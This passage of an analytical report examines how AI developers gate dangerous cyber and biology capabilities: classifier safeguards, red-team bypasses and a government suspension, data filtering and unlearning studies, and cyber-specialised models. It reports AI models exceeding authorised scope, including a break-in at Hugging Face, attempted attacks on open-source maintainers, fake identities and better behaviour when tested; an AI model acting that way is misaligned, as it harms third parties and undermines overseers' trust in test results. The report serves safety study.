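A testing program could miss a switch that a user would see. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a switch from Fable to Opus could happen partway through a task, and it appeared in a separate log entry, not in the answer. A tester who collected only the answers would have credited Fable with Opus's work. Testers had to search the logs to separate the two.

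Testers who used the API had a different problem, which was how to score refusals. If they counted a refusal as a failure, they measured the classifiers along with the model, but if they let Opus retry, they measured a mixture of two models. They couldn't avoid the choice by testing Mythos, because Anthropic had not released it publicly. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private test because Anthropic would have kept the questions for 30 days.

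DeepLearning.AI's article concludes that the safeguards made direct measurement of Fable's capabilities impossible. This slightly overstates the problem, because careful testers could isolate the tasks that Fable had finished alone. But those tasks were only part of the test, and the missing ones were concentrated in particular subjects. The article points out, more persuasively, that Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, so a score for Fable describes the service on the day of the test, even if the weights never change.

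Anthropic's own results have the same complication. Anthropic left the safeguards on for Fable 5.1's published scores, so Opus models completed some of the tasks and a few blocked tasks scored zero. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Because the weights are identical, the safeguards probably explain most of that difference, apart from chance variation between runs. Publishing both scores is sensible because buyers can see how the service performs and safety researchers can see what the underlying model can do.

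### How well did the gate hold before launch?

Before launch, Anthropic and several outside groups tried to get past Fable's cyber safeguards. Some attacked Fable itself, while others attacked Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards.

| Tester | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two narrow bypasses in about 100,000 attempts |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | No bypass in 2,000 submissions |
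| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Completed 5% of short cyber tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Several narrow bypasses, including one that produced a Firefox attack |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | Single answers within hours, and some multi-step work after about two more days |

No one found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks most or all of the blocked cyber tasks. The clearest comparison with earlier safeguards comes from the automated attacker, which could take up to 400 turns on a task, break it into smaller pieces and go back whenever the safeguards blocked it. The attacker completed 57% of the tasks on Opus 4.8 with that model's normal safeguards, so the 5% under the newer safeguards was a large improvement.

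The bug bounties are weaker evidence than their size suggests. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, but real attackers may be able to do both.

Another external partner reported that Fable complied with none of its harmful single-message requests, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But within a few hours, the UK institute, a government body, developed a new method that got answers to single harmful questions. The safeguards were evidently better at stopping known jailbreaks than new ones developed by skilled people. The institute was still improving its attack when Anthropic released the model.

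Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand only "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". It planned to detect and repair whatever got through, relying on monitoring as well as the gate. Whether several days is enough depends on how quickly the provider notices an attack and how much harm the attacker can do in the meantime.

The gate also protects the knowledge only while Anthropic controls the weights, because the classifiers would not stop someone who had a copy. In the system card, the company judged that a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of obtaining the model's unprotected biology abilities, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think such states were making this a priority.

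### The June 2026 suspension

Within three days of Fable's launch, researchers at Amazon had found a way past its cyber safeguards, and their report had reached the US government. They had used the bypass to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

On Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known use of US export control powers of this kind.

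In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says the letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and objects that it contained no specific details of the security concern. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, the company shut off both models for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

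Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor because, in its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models, could reproduce the one exploit that had been demonstrated. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it reviewed the evidence with the government and with Amazon, whose researchers had found the problem, so it could not freely invent the details.

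On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

Fable came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. An external gate has the advantage that it can be repaired quickly. Anthropic trained the new classifier in under three weeks without changing the main model, whereas SudoLM's owner would probably have to retrain the language model to withdraw a leaked key.

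After the repair, the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine programming and debugging. If Anthropic was right about the bypass, this was a bad trade-off for programmers, because the classifier was blocking help they could get from weaker models anyway. The company presumably accepted it because the alternative was no service at all.

### Were the shared weights to blame?

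The suspension was especially odd for the defenders who used Mythos. They lost access to it because of a flaw in a cyber safeguard that Anthropic had already lifted for their accounts, so the bypass gave them nothing new.

A hole in Fable's safeguards was alarming because Fable and Mythos shared the same weights. The public product had all of Mythos's skill at attacking software, behind the classifiers. Even if this bypass reached only routine defensive work, officials could reasonably wonder whether the next one would reach further. If Fable had been a separate version without that skill, getting past its classifiers would have exposed much less, and the government would have had less reason to act.

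The government could have suspended only Fable until Anthropic repaired the classifier, even though Fable and Mythos shared weights. Instead, it named both configurations in the order and divided users by nationality, which it could also have done if their weights had been different. Since the letter gave no specifics, outsiders can't tell whether officials were worried only about the bypass or also about foreigners using Mythos with permission. Officials later treated the two products separately, letting some American organisations use Mythos again while Fable was still unavailable to everyone.

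American users lost access for a third reason. The order did not apply to them, but Anthropic's accounts didn't record the information needed to tell which users it covered. An external gate can enforce a new rule immediately only if the provider already has the relevant information about each user. Anthropic had no notice, but with some, it might have been able to collect that information for Mythos, which had a small number of vetted partners.

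The shared design helped cause the alarm, while the government's choice of remedy and the missing nationality records spread the damage to vetted users. Separate weights would have reduced the first problem but would not have prevented the other two. Vetted customers also could not have planned for the interruption. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* presents the lack of a set US process for approving such models as the most important lesson.

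### How the blocked areas changed

Anthropic began to narrow the safeguards soon after Fable returned, starting with biology, where it had blocked almost everything at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that a new classifier reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. To build it, Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier on new examples.

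People could now ask Fable about laboratory results, symptoms and biology lessons with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's explanation resembles Wybitul's argument about the grey zone. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

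In September, Fable 5.1 brought a similar change in cybersecurity. Claude Code users could expect around 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards than before. Anthropic also describes this as a 60% reduction in false positives, but that may overstate how much the classifier improved, because part of the reduction came from Anthropic now allowing Fable to look for vulnerabilities in software. Anthropic still blocked writing exploits, trying to break into systems to test them, and searching compiled programs for flaws.

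In June, the Amazon researchers had mostly got Fable to find vulnerabilities. Three months after the government suspended the service over their report, Anthropic was offering much of the same ability as an ordinary feature. Much of what counts as a bypass therefore depends on what the provider allows at the time. The June order may still have been justified, because the report also included an exploit and Anthropic had since strengthened its safeguards.

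The trend continued with version 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the two are still the same underlying model. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic said that the safeguards were as strong as before, but a lower number of blocked requests can't establish that, because a classifier that misses more attacks also blocks less. Attempts to break through the safeguards are better evidence. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned tests from two outside organisations as well as automated attacks, and it reported no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity.

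By November the remaining safeguards reduced performance very little on some professional work. On a test of scientific research tasks performed with software tools, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. But these are again averages over many people's work, so they don't show how much the safeguards affect a specialist. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page, most of the company's apps still send blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5, although it now sells the newer Opus 5.5 for everyday work. The vaccine researcher's question about surface proteins is virology, so Opus 5 will probably answer it unless Anthropic has approved her for the life sciences programme.

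## Does a version trained without the knowledge stay without it?

Fable's classifiers control access to a model whose weights contain the restricted biology. A provider that wants stricter separation can train two models from scratch. It removes the restricted subject from the public version's training data, a method called data filtering. It trains the second version on everything and gives only approved users access. How well this protects the knowledge depends on how well the filter works and whether anyone later teaches the public version the subject.

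### How developers filter training data

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, one on unfiltered data and others on filtered versions of it. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens of text.

Dangerous material would be hazardous to collect, so the researchers defined the subject with a stand-in, WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on dual-use biology. Experts wrote the questions to be close to bioweapons knowledge without being harmful themselves.

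The next step was to find the relevant documents among hundreds of millions. A language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and software flagged any training document that contained two or more of these terms. The strong filter removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The weak filter did the same in the main stage. In the final stage, a classifier checked the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones, so the weak filter removed only 4.96% of that stage's documents. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

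Testing the finished models was difficult because some WMDP-Bio questions can be answered without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also added a stricter format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. To check general ability, they used exams in other subjects and tests of common sense and reading.

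### What did the filtered models fail to learn?

In the stricter format, O'Brien's filtered models did no better than chance on dual-use biology. On the ordinary multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models in which the researchers had suppressed that knowledge after training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

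Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a much smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, where they removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The model's score on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on general knowledge, code or prose. They call this a 33% reduction, which is correct if one counts only the score above the 25% expected from guessing. But the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, so there was little knowledge to remove. They describe the model only as medium-sized, don't publish the share of data they removed, and leave the effect of later retraining to future work.

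OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, is less encouraging. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company filtered out hazardous biology data and also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. The paper compares gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. After further training stopped both models from refusing, they performed about equally well on biology. This comparison mainly tests the halving, and it suggests that a model can learn nearly as much from half of the biology data as from all of it. A provider that wants a model to lack this knowledge would therefore have to remove almost all of the relevant data.

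Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, came closer to that by deleting individual words and phrases, and also tested removing whole documents. They used medicine as the stand-in subject. Their largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion weights, scored near chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams but kept their scores in unrelated subjects. Filtering had more effect in larger models. Roland and colleagues found the same trend, and removable modules remained nearly as effective as filtering.

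### Is the knowledge absent or only suppressed?

A provider could avoid the second training run by training the restricted subject out of the full model, which is called unlearning. Some methods make the correct text less likely, some disrupt the model's internal activity when the subject comes up, and some teach it wrong answers. *K-Bench* (2026) distinguishes these from methods that leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model is running, which may block an answer without changing the knowledge behind it. A trained gate deliberately keeps the knowledge in the model. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which proposes such a gate, acknowledges the risk if someone bypasses it.

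After unlearning, a model may fail a test because the knowledge has gone or because it has become harder to reach. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise way to tell these apart. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine that it dated from 1949 instead, and that the model had learned that. If unlearning really removes the fact, the final weights should show no sign of which year was correct. In symbols,

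I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, Y is the correct answer, and I measures how much the weights reveal about it.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test. They collected facts where knowing one doesn't help you guess another, such as the years of unrelated events, and divided them into five groups. They applied unlearning to all five groups, then retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. The retraining never supplied the answers in the fifth group, so if the model could then give them, it must still have had them after the unlearning.

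Retraining could usually recover the unlearned knowledge. Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, at strengths that left the model's other abilities largely intact. After retraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy of an original model given the same retraining. That ratio overstates the recovery somewhat, because a model without the knowledge would still guess some answers correctly. But accuracy returned close to its original level on all three sets of facts learned in pre-training.

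The researchers also checked that the retraining wasn't itself teaching the answers. A model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays scored only 31.2% on the held-out ones after retraining on the others. There was one exception to the recovery results. When the researchers had added the birthdays by fine-tuning, two of the three unlearning methods kept the recovery rate below 35%. A company that had fine-tuned its assistant on the salary file might therefore have a better chance of removing it than a provider has of removing virology. But this is only one invented dataset, and a failed recovery doesn't prove removal, since a method could leave each fact hidden in a different part of the network.

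O'Brien and colleagues also trained their models further on Wikipedia text unrelated to bioweapons. The models with suppressed knowledge quickly began to answer the dual-use questions again, while the filtered models did not improve. A customer could undo suppression this way by accident.

### How much retraining restores the subject?

Someone with the weights and the missing material can teach a filtered model the subject. But O'Brien's models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of specialist text. Earlier safeguards, added after pre-training, consistently failed within several hundred steps.

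Two smaller studies measured how much text a filtered model needs to catch up with an unfiltered one, and got very different results. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medicine from models trained on educational web pages.

| Study | Weights in the model | Subject removed | Retraining text after filtering | Retraining text after unlearning |
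|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Dual-use biology | Resisted up to 305 million tokens | Not measured in tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 85 to 92 million tokens | 13 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | 0.10 million tokens | 0.15 million tokens (unlearning added to filtering) |

The 0.10 million tokens in the last row are about one novel's worth of medical articles. The figures may differ partly because the studies used different tests. Glarou and Jaggi stopped training when the model could predict the text of medical papers as well as an unfiltered model could, and some of that improvement may come from learning the papers' style. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about the content. None of these figures measures the strength of filtering in general.

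Glarou and Jaggi also tried a stronger treatment. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, making the model slightly worse at predicting them. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many but still only 0.01% of the text it had trained on.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates computing costs of about $50 for one retraining run like O'Brien's and less than $100 for undoing the filter, if the attacker already had suitable text. The paper's own experiments used models trained on protein sequences instead of prose. Removing viral proteins from the training data made these models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses, but retraining the largest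 one, with three billion weights, restored its performance for less than $80.

O'Brien and colleagues expected the data to be the main obstacle. They point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and that assembling dangerous material would take rarer expertise. This argument is plausible for laboratory know-how scattered across many papers, but much weaker for viral proteins, because most of the sequences are in public databases. The protection therefore depends on the subject, and it is weakest where someone has already collected the missing material.

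*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) disputes that missing knowledge explains the resistance of O'Brien's models. In its retraining runs, an adjustment that took little compute and left the models' answers unchanged could erase or reverse the filtered model's advantage. These runs lasted fewer than 300 steps, and they aren't evidence that the filtered model had contained the biology knowledge all along. But they do show that a step count measures resistance to only one attack, and a better attack may need fewer steps.

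### What filters miss and what they remove by mistake

When a filter mislabels documents, it leaves some hazardous material in the training data and removes some that is harmless. Shilov and colleagues report that O'Brien's filter caught 98% of the hazardous biology, but that only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous.

A model can learn restricted knowledge from the little that a filter misses. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to keep Spanish out of a model by filtering a collection of English and Spanish children's stories. They deliberately left some Spanish stories unlabelled, and the model's Spanish improved quickly when the filter missed even a few. Restricted facts also appear in stray sentences within otherwise harmless documents, which is why Rathi and Radford filtered individual words. They found that a developer can compensate for a poor classifier by setting it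 to remove more, though this also removes useful text.

A classifier can score well on tests and still be a poor filter. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on sample documents written by AI. When they used the most accurate one to double-check a smaller classifier's choices, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained without filtering. They suspect that real training documents differed too much from the samples.

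Even with perfect labels, harmful and useful knowledge would still overlap, because both depend on some of the same basic knowledge. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering out medicine raised the error on biology questions about a third as much as it raised the error on medical questions. The overlap can also help an attacker. Maiwald and colleagues gave a filtered protein model extra training on measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had not excluded. This closed more than half of the gap between the model's score on virus predictions and the unfiltered model's original score.

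Cybersecurity may be the hardest case for filtering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists it as an open problem because offensive hacking is hard to separate from defensive work. A filter strict enough to remove Mythos 5's skill at attacking software might weaken the public version so much that few programmers would buy it.

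### Can the user simply supply what is missing?

A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing knowledge when a document supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues asked their models 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, with and without the relevant abstract, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Combining filtering with a suppression method made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination held up when the models were both retrained and given documents.

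Search tools can also supply the missing knowledge automatically. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to browse the web to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it, because OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing substantially raises scores on biology tests. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper could read it without a model. That is true of a single fact, but a novice may not know which papers to look for or how to combine them, and a capable model with a search tool could help with both. A provider that filters its public version therefore still needs some control over what the model retrieves.

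### What changes if the weights are stolen or published?

A customer who can only send prompts to the provider's computers can't retrain the model. The retraining figures matter when outsiders obtain the weights or the provider sells fine-tuning as a service. In the second case, the provider can at least inspect the customer's training data.

An external gate can't restrict people who have their own copy of the weights, and as Casper and colleagues explain, the developer can't monitor or recall those copies. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o overly agreeable, then returned users to an earlier version. OpenAI could not do that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

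Suppressing the knowledge gives little protection, since a short period of retraining undoes it. If the training data is filtered instead, a thief who copies the public version gets a model that lacks most of the restricted knowledge. He then has to find the material, retrain the model and check that it learned correctly. The evidence so far suggests that this would delay a well-prepared group only briefly, but it could stop people who lack the data or the skill. Filtering also lets a provider publish the public version, which would be reckless if classifiers were its only protection.

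But the full version still exists, and a capable state would presumably try to steal that one. Separating the versions does make the full one easier to guard. At present, every computer that serves Fable to the public also holds Mythos's weights. If the public version had its own filtered weights, the provider could keep the full version on fewer machines with fewer staff around them.

### What do approved users lose?

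If a vaccine researcher asks the filtered version about viral surface proteins, her biosafety certificate doesn't help, because the model isn't withholding an answer that the certificate could unlock. She and every other approved user need accounts on the version trained with this knowledge.

A user who asks the public version about the missing subject may get a false answer instead of a clear refusal. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". A provider would have to train the public version to decline such questions, and how well this works depends on the kind of filtering. After the same refusal training, a model filtered word by word declined medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model and answered other questions normally. A model filtered by whole documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

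Mistakes in filtering the training data also take longer to correct. Anthropic could retrain Fable's classifiers within weeks without retraining the main model, but if a filter removes harmless immunology along with the virology, the provider has to train the model again. Casper and colleagues warn that the provider may discover the error only at the end of a long training run.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a partial remedy that relies on the filtered model's ability to read. The provider could connect it to a database of dual-use material only for trusted users. The researcher could then get her answer about surface proteins from the public version, if the database contained it. This should work well for facts that fit in a document, but probably less well for troubleshooting a failed experiment, where she needs a model that has learned the subject.

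## What happens when a company trains a special version for vetted users?

Filtering creates two versions by leaving knowledge out of the public one. In cybersecurity, OpenAI instead leaves the hacking skill in its public model, behind safeguards, and trains a second version further for approved security researchers. It released four of these further-trained versions between April and November 2026. It also gives some approved users the general model with looser safeguards, so it uses both a shared model and separate versions. Its test results help show what the extra training adds.

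### From an identity check to two tiers

*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, February 2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could help either a defender or an attacker. GPT-5.3-Codex, then OpenAI's strongest model for cybersecurity, had two layers of protection. OpenAI had trained it to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing login details, and classifiers outside the model watched for suspicious activity. Both layers could get in the way of honest security work. The Trusted Access programme used evidence of identity and trust to reduce that friction, and teams that needed a more capable or more permissive model could apply to an invitation-only scheme.

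OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with protections for High cyber capability, the level below Critical, which is the top of OpenAI's risk scale. The first special version, GPT-5.4-Cyber, came out a month later. According to AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity*, it refused legitimate security work less often than general models did. It could also reverse-engineer compiled programs, working out what a program does without its source code. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May.

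Defenders still complained, and Axios's *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many were getting high refusal rates from leading models of all kinds. On 10 August OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber and divided Daybreak, its programme for defenders, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users the general model (GPT-5.6 Sol at the time) without the cyber safeguards that apply to everyone else. Daybreak Red gives them the specially trained models, so it differs from the public service in its weights as well as its safeguards. A day later OpenAI began offering both tiers through Amazon's cloud, and its *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) describes the same division there.

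GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, is a version of the newer general model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI first offered it to a small number of approved customers because of concerns that it could strengthen cyberattacks if misused (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, 2026).

Further training could help these customers by making the model refuse less of their work, do the work better, or be less likely to attack something without permission. OpenAI has evidence on all three effects, but it is much stronger for the first.

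### Does the special version refuse less?

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of how often each model responded to advanced requests, including requests to bypass a login, chain several exploits together and gain more control over a system than an account allows.

| Access | Model | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
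| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the outer safeguards gained Blue users half a percentage point. Almost all the refusals came from Sol itself, because OpenAI had trained it to decline such work. One published example was a request for a tool that decrypts Chrome's stored cookies on a Mac without triggering the system's permission prompts. Sol refused it both with and without the safeguards. GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused it, even though only approved users could access that model, but GPT-5.6-Cyber answered it.

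A provider can open an external gate for a user, but she still won't get an answer if the model behind it has been trained to refuse. Anthropic has less room to train refusals into Fable, because Mythos's users need answers from the same weights. OpenAI can train its public model to refuse as firmly as it likes, because the researchers who need those answers have another model to use. If an attacker gets past the classifiers, the public model may still refuse. In principle, a trained gate like SudoLM's could make one model refuse the public and answer vetted users, but the results for such gates so far are too uneven to rely on.

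The jump from 2% to 95% reflects fewer refusals and doesn't measure how much more useful Red is than Blue. OpenAI wrote the test to measure reduced refusals, so it presumably chose the sort of request that Sol declines. The score also records only whether the model responded, not whether its answer was correct. Most defenders spend their time on other tasks, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking that a patch works, for which OpenAI recommends Blue. But the difference matters a great deal to penetration testers, who are paid to break into clients' systems.

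### Is it any better at the work?

ExploitGym tests whether an AI agent can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit that lets the attacker run code of their choice. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%. The general model, GPT-6 Astra, had already scored 42.4% when it came out in September, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The previous special version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, scored 32.1%.

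The special version of GPT-6 scored about 6 points higher than the general version, which scored about 10 points higher than the previous special version. General progress between August and September therefore raised the score more than the specialised training that followed.

Older results seem to show a bigger benefit. VPN Central's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster* gives 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 25.95% for the general GPT-5.5, a gap of more than 13 points. These scores can't be compared directly with the later ones, because by August OpenAI was running ExploitGym on a new implementation of its own. A direct comparison would make GPT-5.6-Cyber, at 32.1%, look worse than GPT-5.5-Cyber, although OpenAI found it to be better on the same test. The gap within each pair is more informative, and it suggests that specialised training added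 less to GPT-6 than to GPT-5.5.

Even the 6-point gap may partly reflect refusals rather than skill, since a model that declines to write an exploit fails the task just like one that doesn't know how. The public version of Astra blocked exploit creation at launch, so its 42.4% is unlikely to describe what an ordinary customer would have got. OpenAI (2026) explained in August that some cyber evaluations lower the safeguards to measure a model's underlying capability. Lowering the outer safeguards would still leave any refusals that Astra had learned in training, as it did for Sol under Blue. If Astra declined some ExploitGym tasks for that reason, the difference in skill is smaller than 6 points.

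With the 5.6 models, the specialised training helped on some tasks and not on others. OpenAI compared GPT-5.6-Cyber with Sol on four tests.

| Test | Task | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| OpenAI's test of new vulnerabilities | Find unknown flaws in current open-source software, show their impact and judge their severity | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
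| OpenAI's test of discovery and reporting | Find vulnerabilities in a codebase that has a known one, and write them up | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| ExploitBench | Build a full exploit against Chrome's JavaScript engine, with more defences left on | GPT-5.6 Sol |

OpenAI thinks its special version did worse on the third test because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. On ExploitBench, Sol got further within the standard limit of 300 turns, but the gap narrowed when both models had 600. These failings are modest, but a customer who moved from Blue to Red expecting it to be better at everything would have been disappointed.

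The ExploitBench result is also surprising given the refusal figures. Under Blue, Sol refused 98% of the advanced requests but did better than the special version at building a full browser exploit. Perhaps the benchmark's instructions made the work look authorised, while a bare request for a tool that steals cookies did not. Whatever the reason, Sol had skills that could not be inferred from how often it refused.

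OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber, the special version of GPT-6, beats Astra on most cyber tasks. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that the outside testing company Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges. Irregular's comparison probably deserves more weight, since OpenAI was launching a product and had reason to stress the difference.

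The models' discoveries in real software are impressive, but they don't show how much the special training helped, because that would require knowing what the general model finds in the same code with the same effort. An early campaign with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high severity. GPT-5.6-Cyber found two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could combine to corrupt memory and escape one of the engine's protective barriers. It also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker greater privileges. General models make such discoveries too. Astra found two unknown vulnerabilities during testing and chained them together, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

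### Does it stay within its permission?

A security researcher may have permission to attack one server but not to touch the one next to it. Checking the researcher's identity doesn't stop the model from moving to the second server on its own.

In July, a combination of OpenAI's models, including Sol and a more capable unreleased model, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models internally on a benchmark and had made them less likely to refuse cybersecurity tasks for the test. OpenAI later said that its normal safeguards would probably have prevented the break-in. But providers relax those safeguards for vetted users, so something else has to keep the models they use within authorized limits.

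OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to keep to the targets a researcher has authorised. To measure this, it built a test called ExploitGym Honeypot, which draws on the July incident. The model gets a difficult assignment, surrounded by supporting services that OpenAI has deliberately made easy to break into. Attacking any of them counts as a violation, even if it would help with the assignment. Riley gives these rates:

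| Model | Safety instructions supplied? | Runs that went out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No | 5.51% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No | 0.07% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Yes | None observed |

That is a drop from about one run in 18 to about one in 1,400. For a company that points the model at live systems, this improvement may matter more than the extra points on ExploitGym.

It is much less clear that the improvement came from making a special version. GPT-5.6-Cyber is based on Sol and GPT-6 Cyber is based on Astra, so they differ in their underlying model as well as their special training. In another of OpenAI's tests, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. GPT-6 Cyber may therefore have inherited much of its restraint from Astra. Testing Astra in the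 same honeypot would separate the two explanations.

Astra's record is also a reason to be careful with a score of zero. Socket points out that outside evaluators saw Astra attempt simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source software and create fake identities, despite its perfect result in OpenAI's test. A model can pass a test of the misconduct its developer anticipated and still misbehave in other situations. It may also behave better when it recognises a test, a limitation that OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for Astra. Even at a violation rate of 0.07%, a firm that ran 10,000 similar sessions without the safety instructions would expect about seven violations.

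OpenAI therefore doesn't rely on the model alone to stay within scope. It advises Daybreak customers to run security work in isolated environments and to list the systems and actions they have authorised, and its programming tool can enforce that list. A separate automatic review can block risky actions before they run. For GPT-6 Cyber, the most permissive model, API requests must by default come from networks that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* also includes measures to detect misuse and block high-risk activity among its approved users.

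### Why the general model still needs its own gate

Astra, the public model, appears to be strong at hacking too, so OpenAI can't worry much less about it just because it guards GPT-6 Cyber, the special version, closely. OpenAI rates both models Critical for cybersecurity, and Astra reached 87% of GPT-6 Cyber's score on ExploitGym.

Outside testers also found that the large jump in ability came with the general model. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts at long attack scenarios on average, against 27% for Sol, and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder test on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberate way in. Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the network without human help in every completed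 run, while Sol never did. None of the three models was a special cyber version, although the institute had disabled their cyber safeguards.

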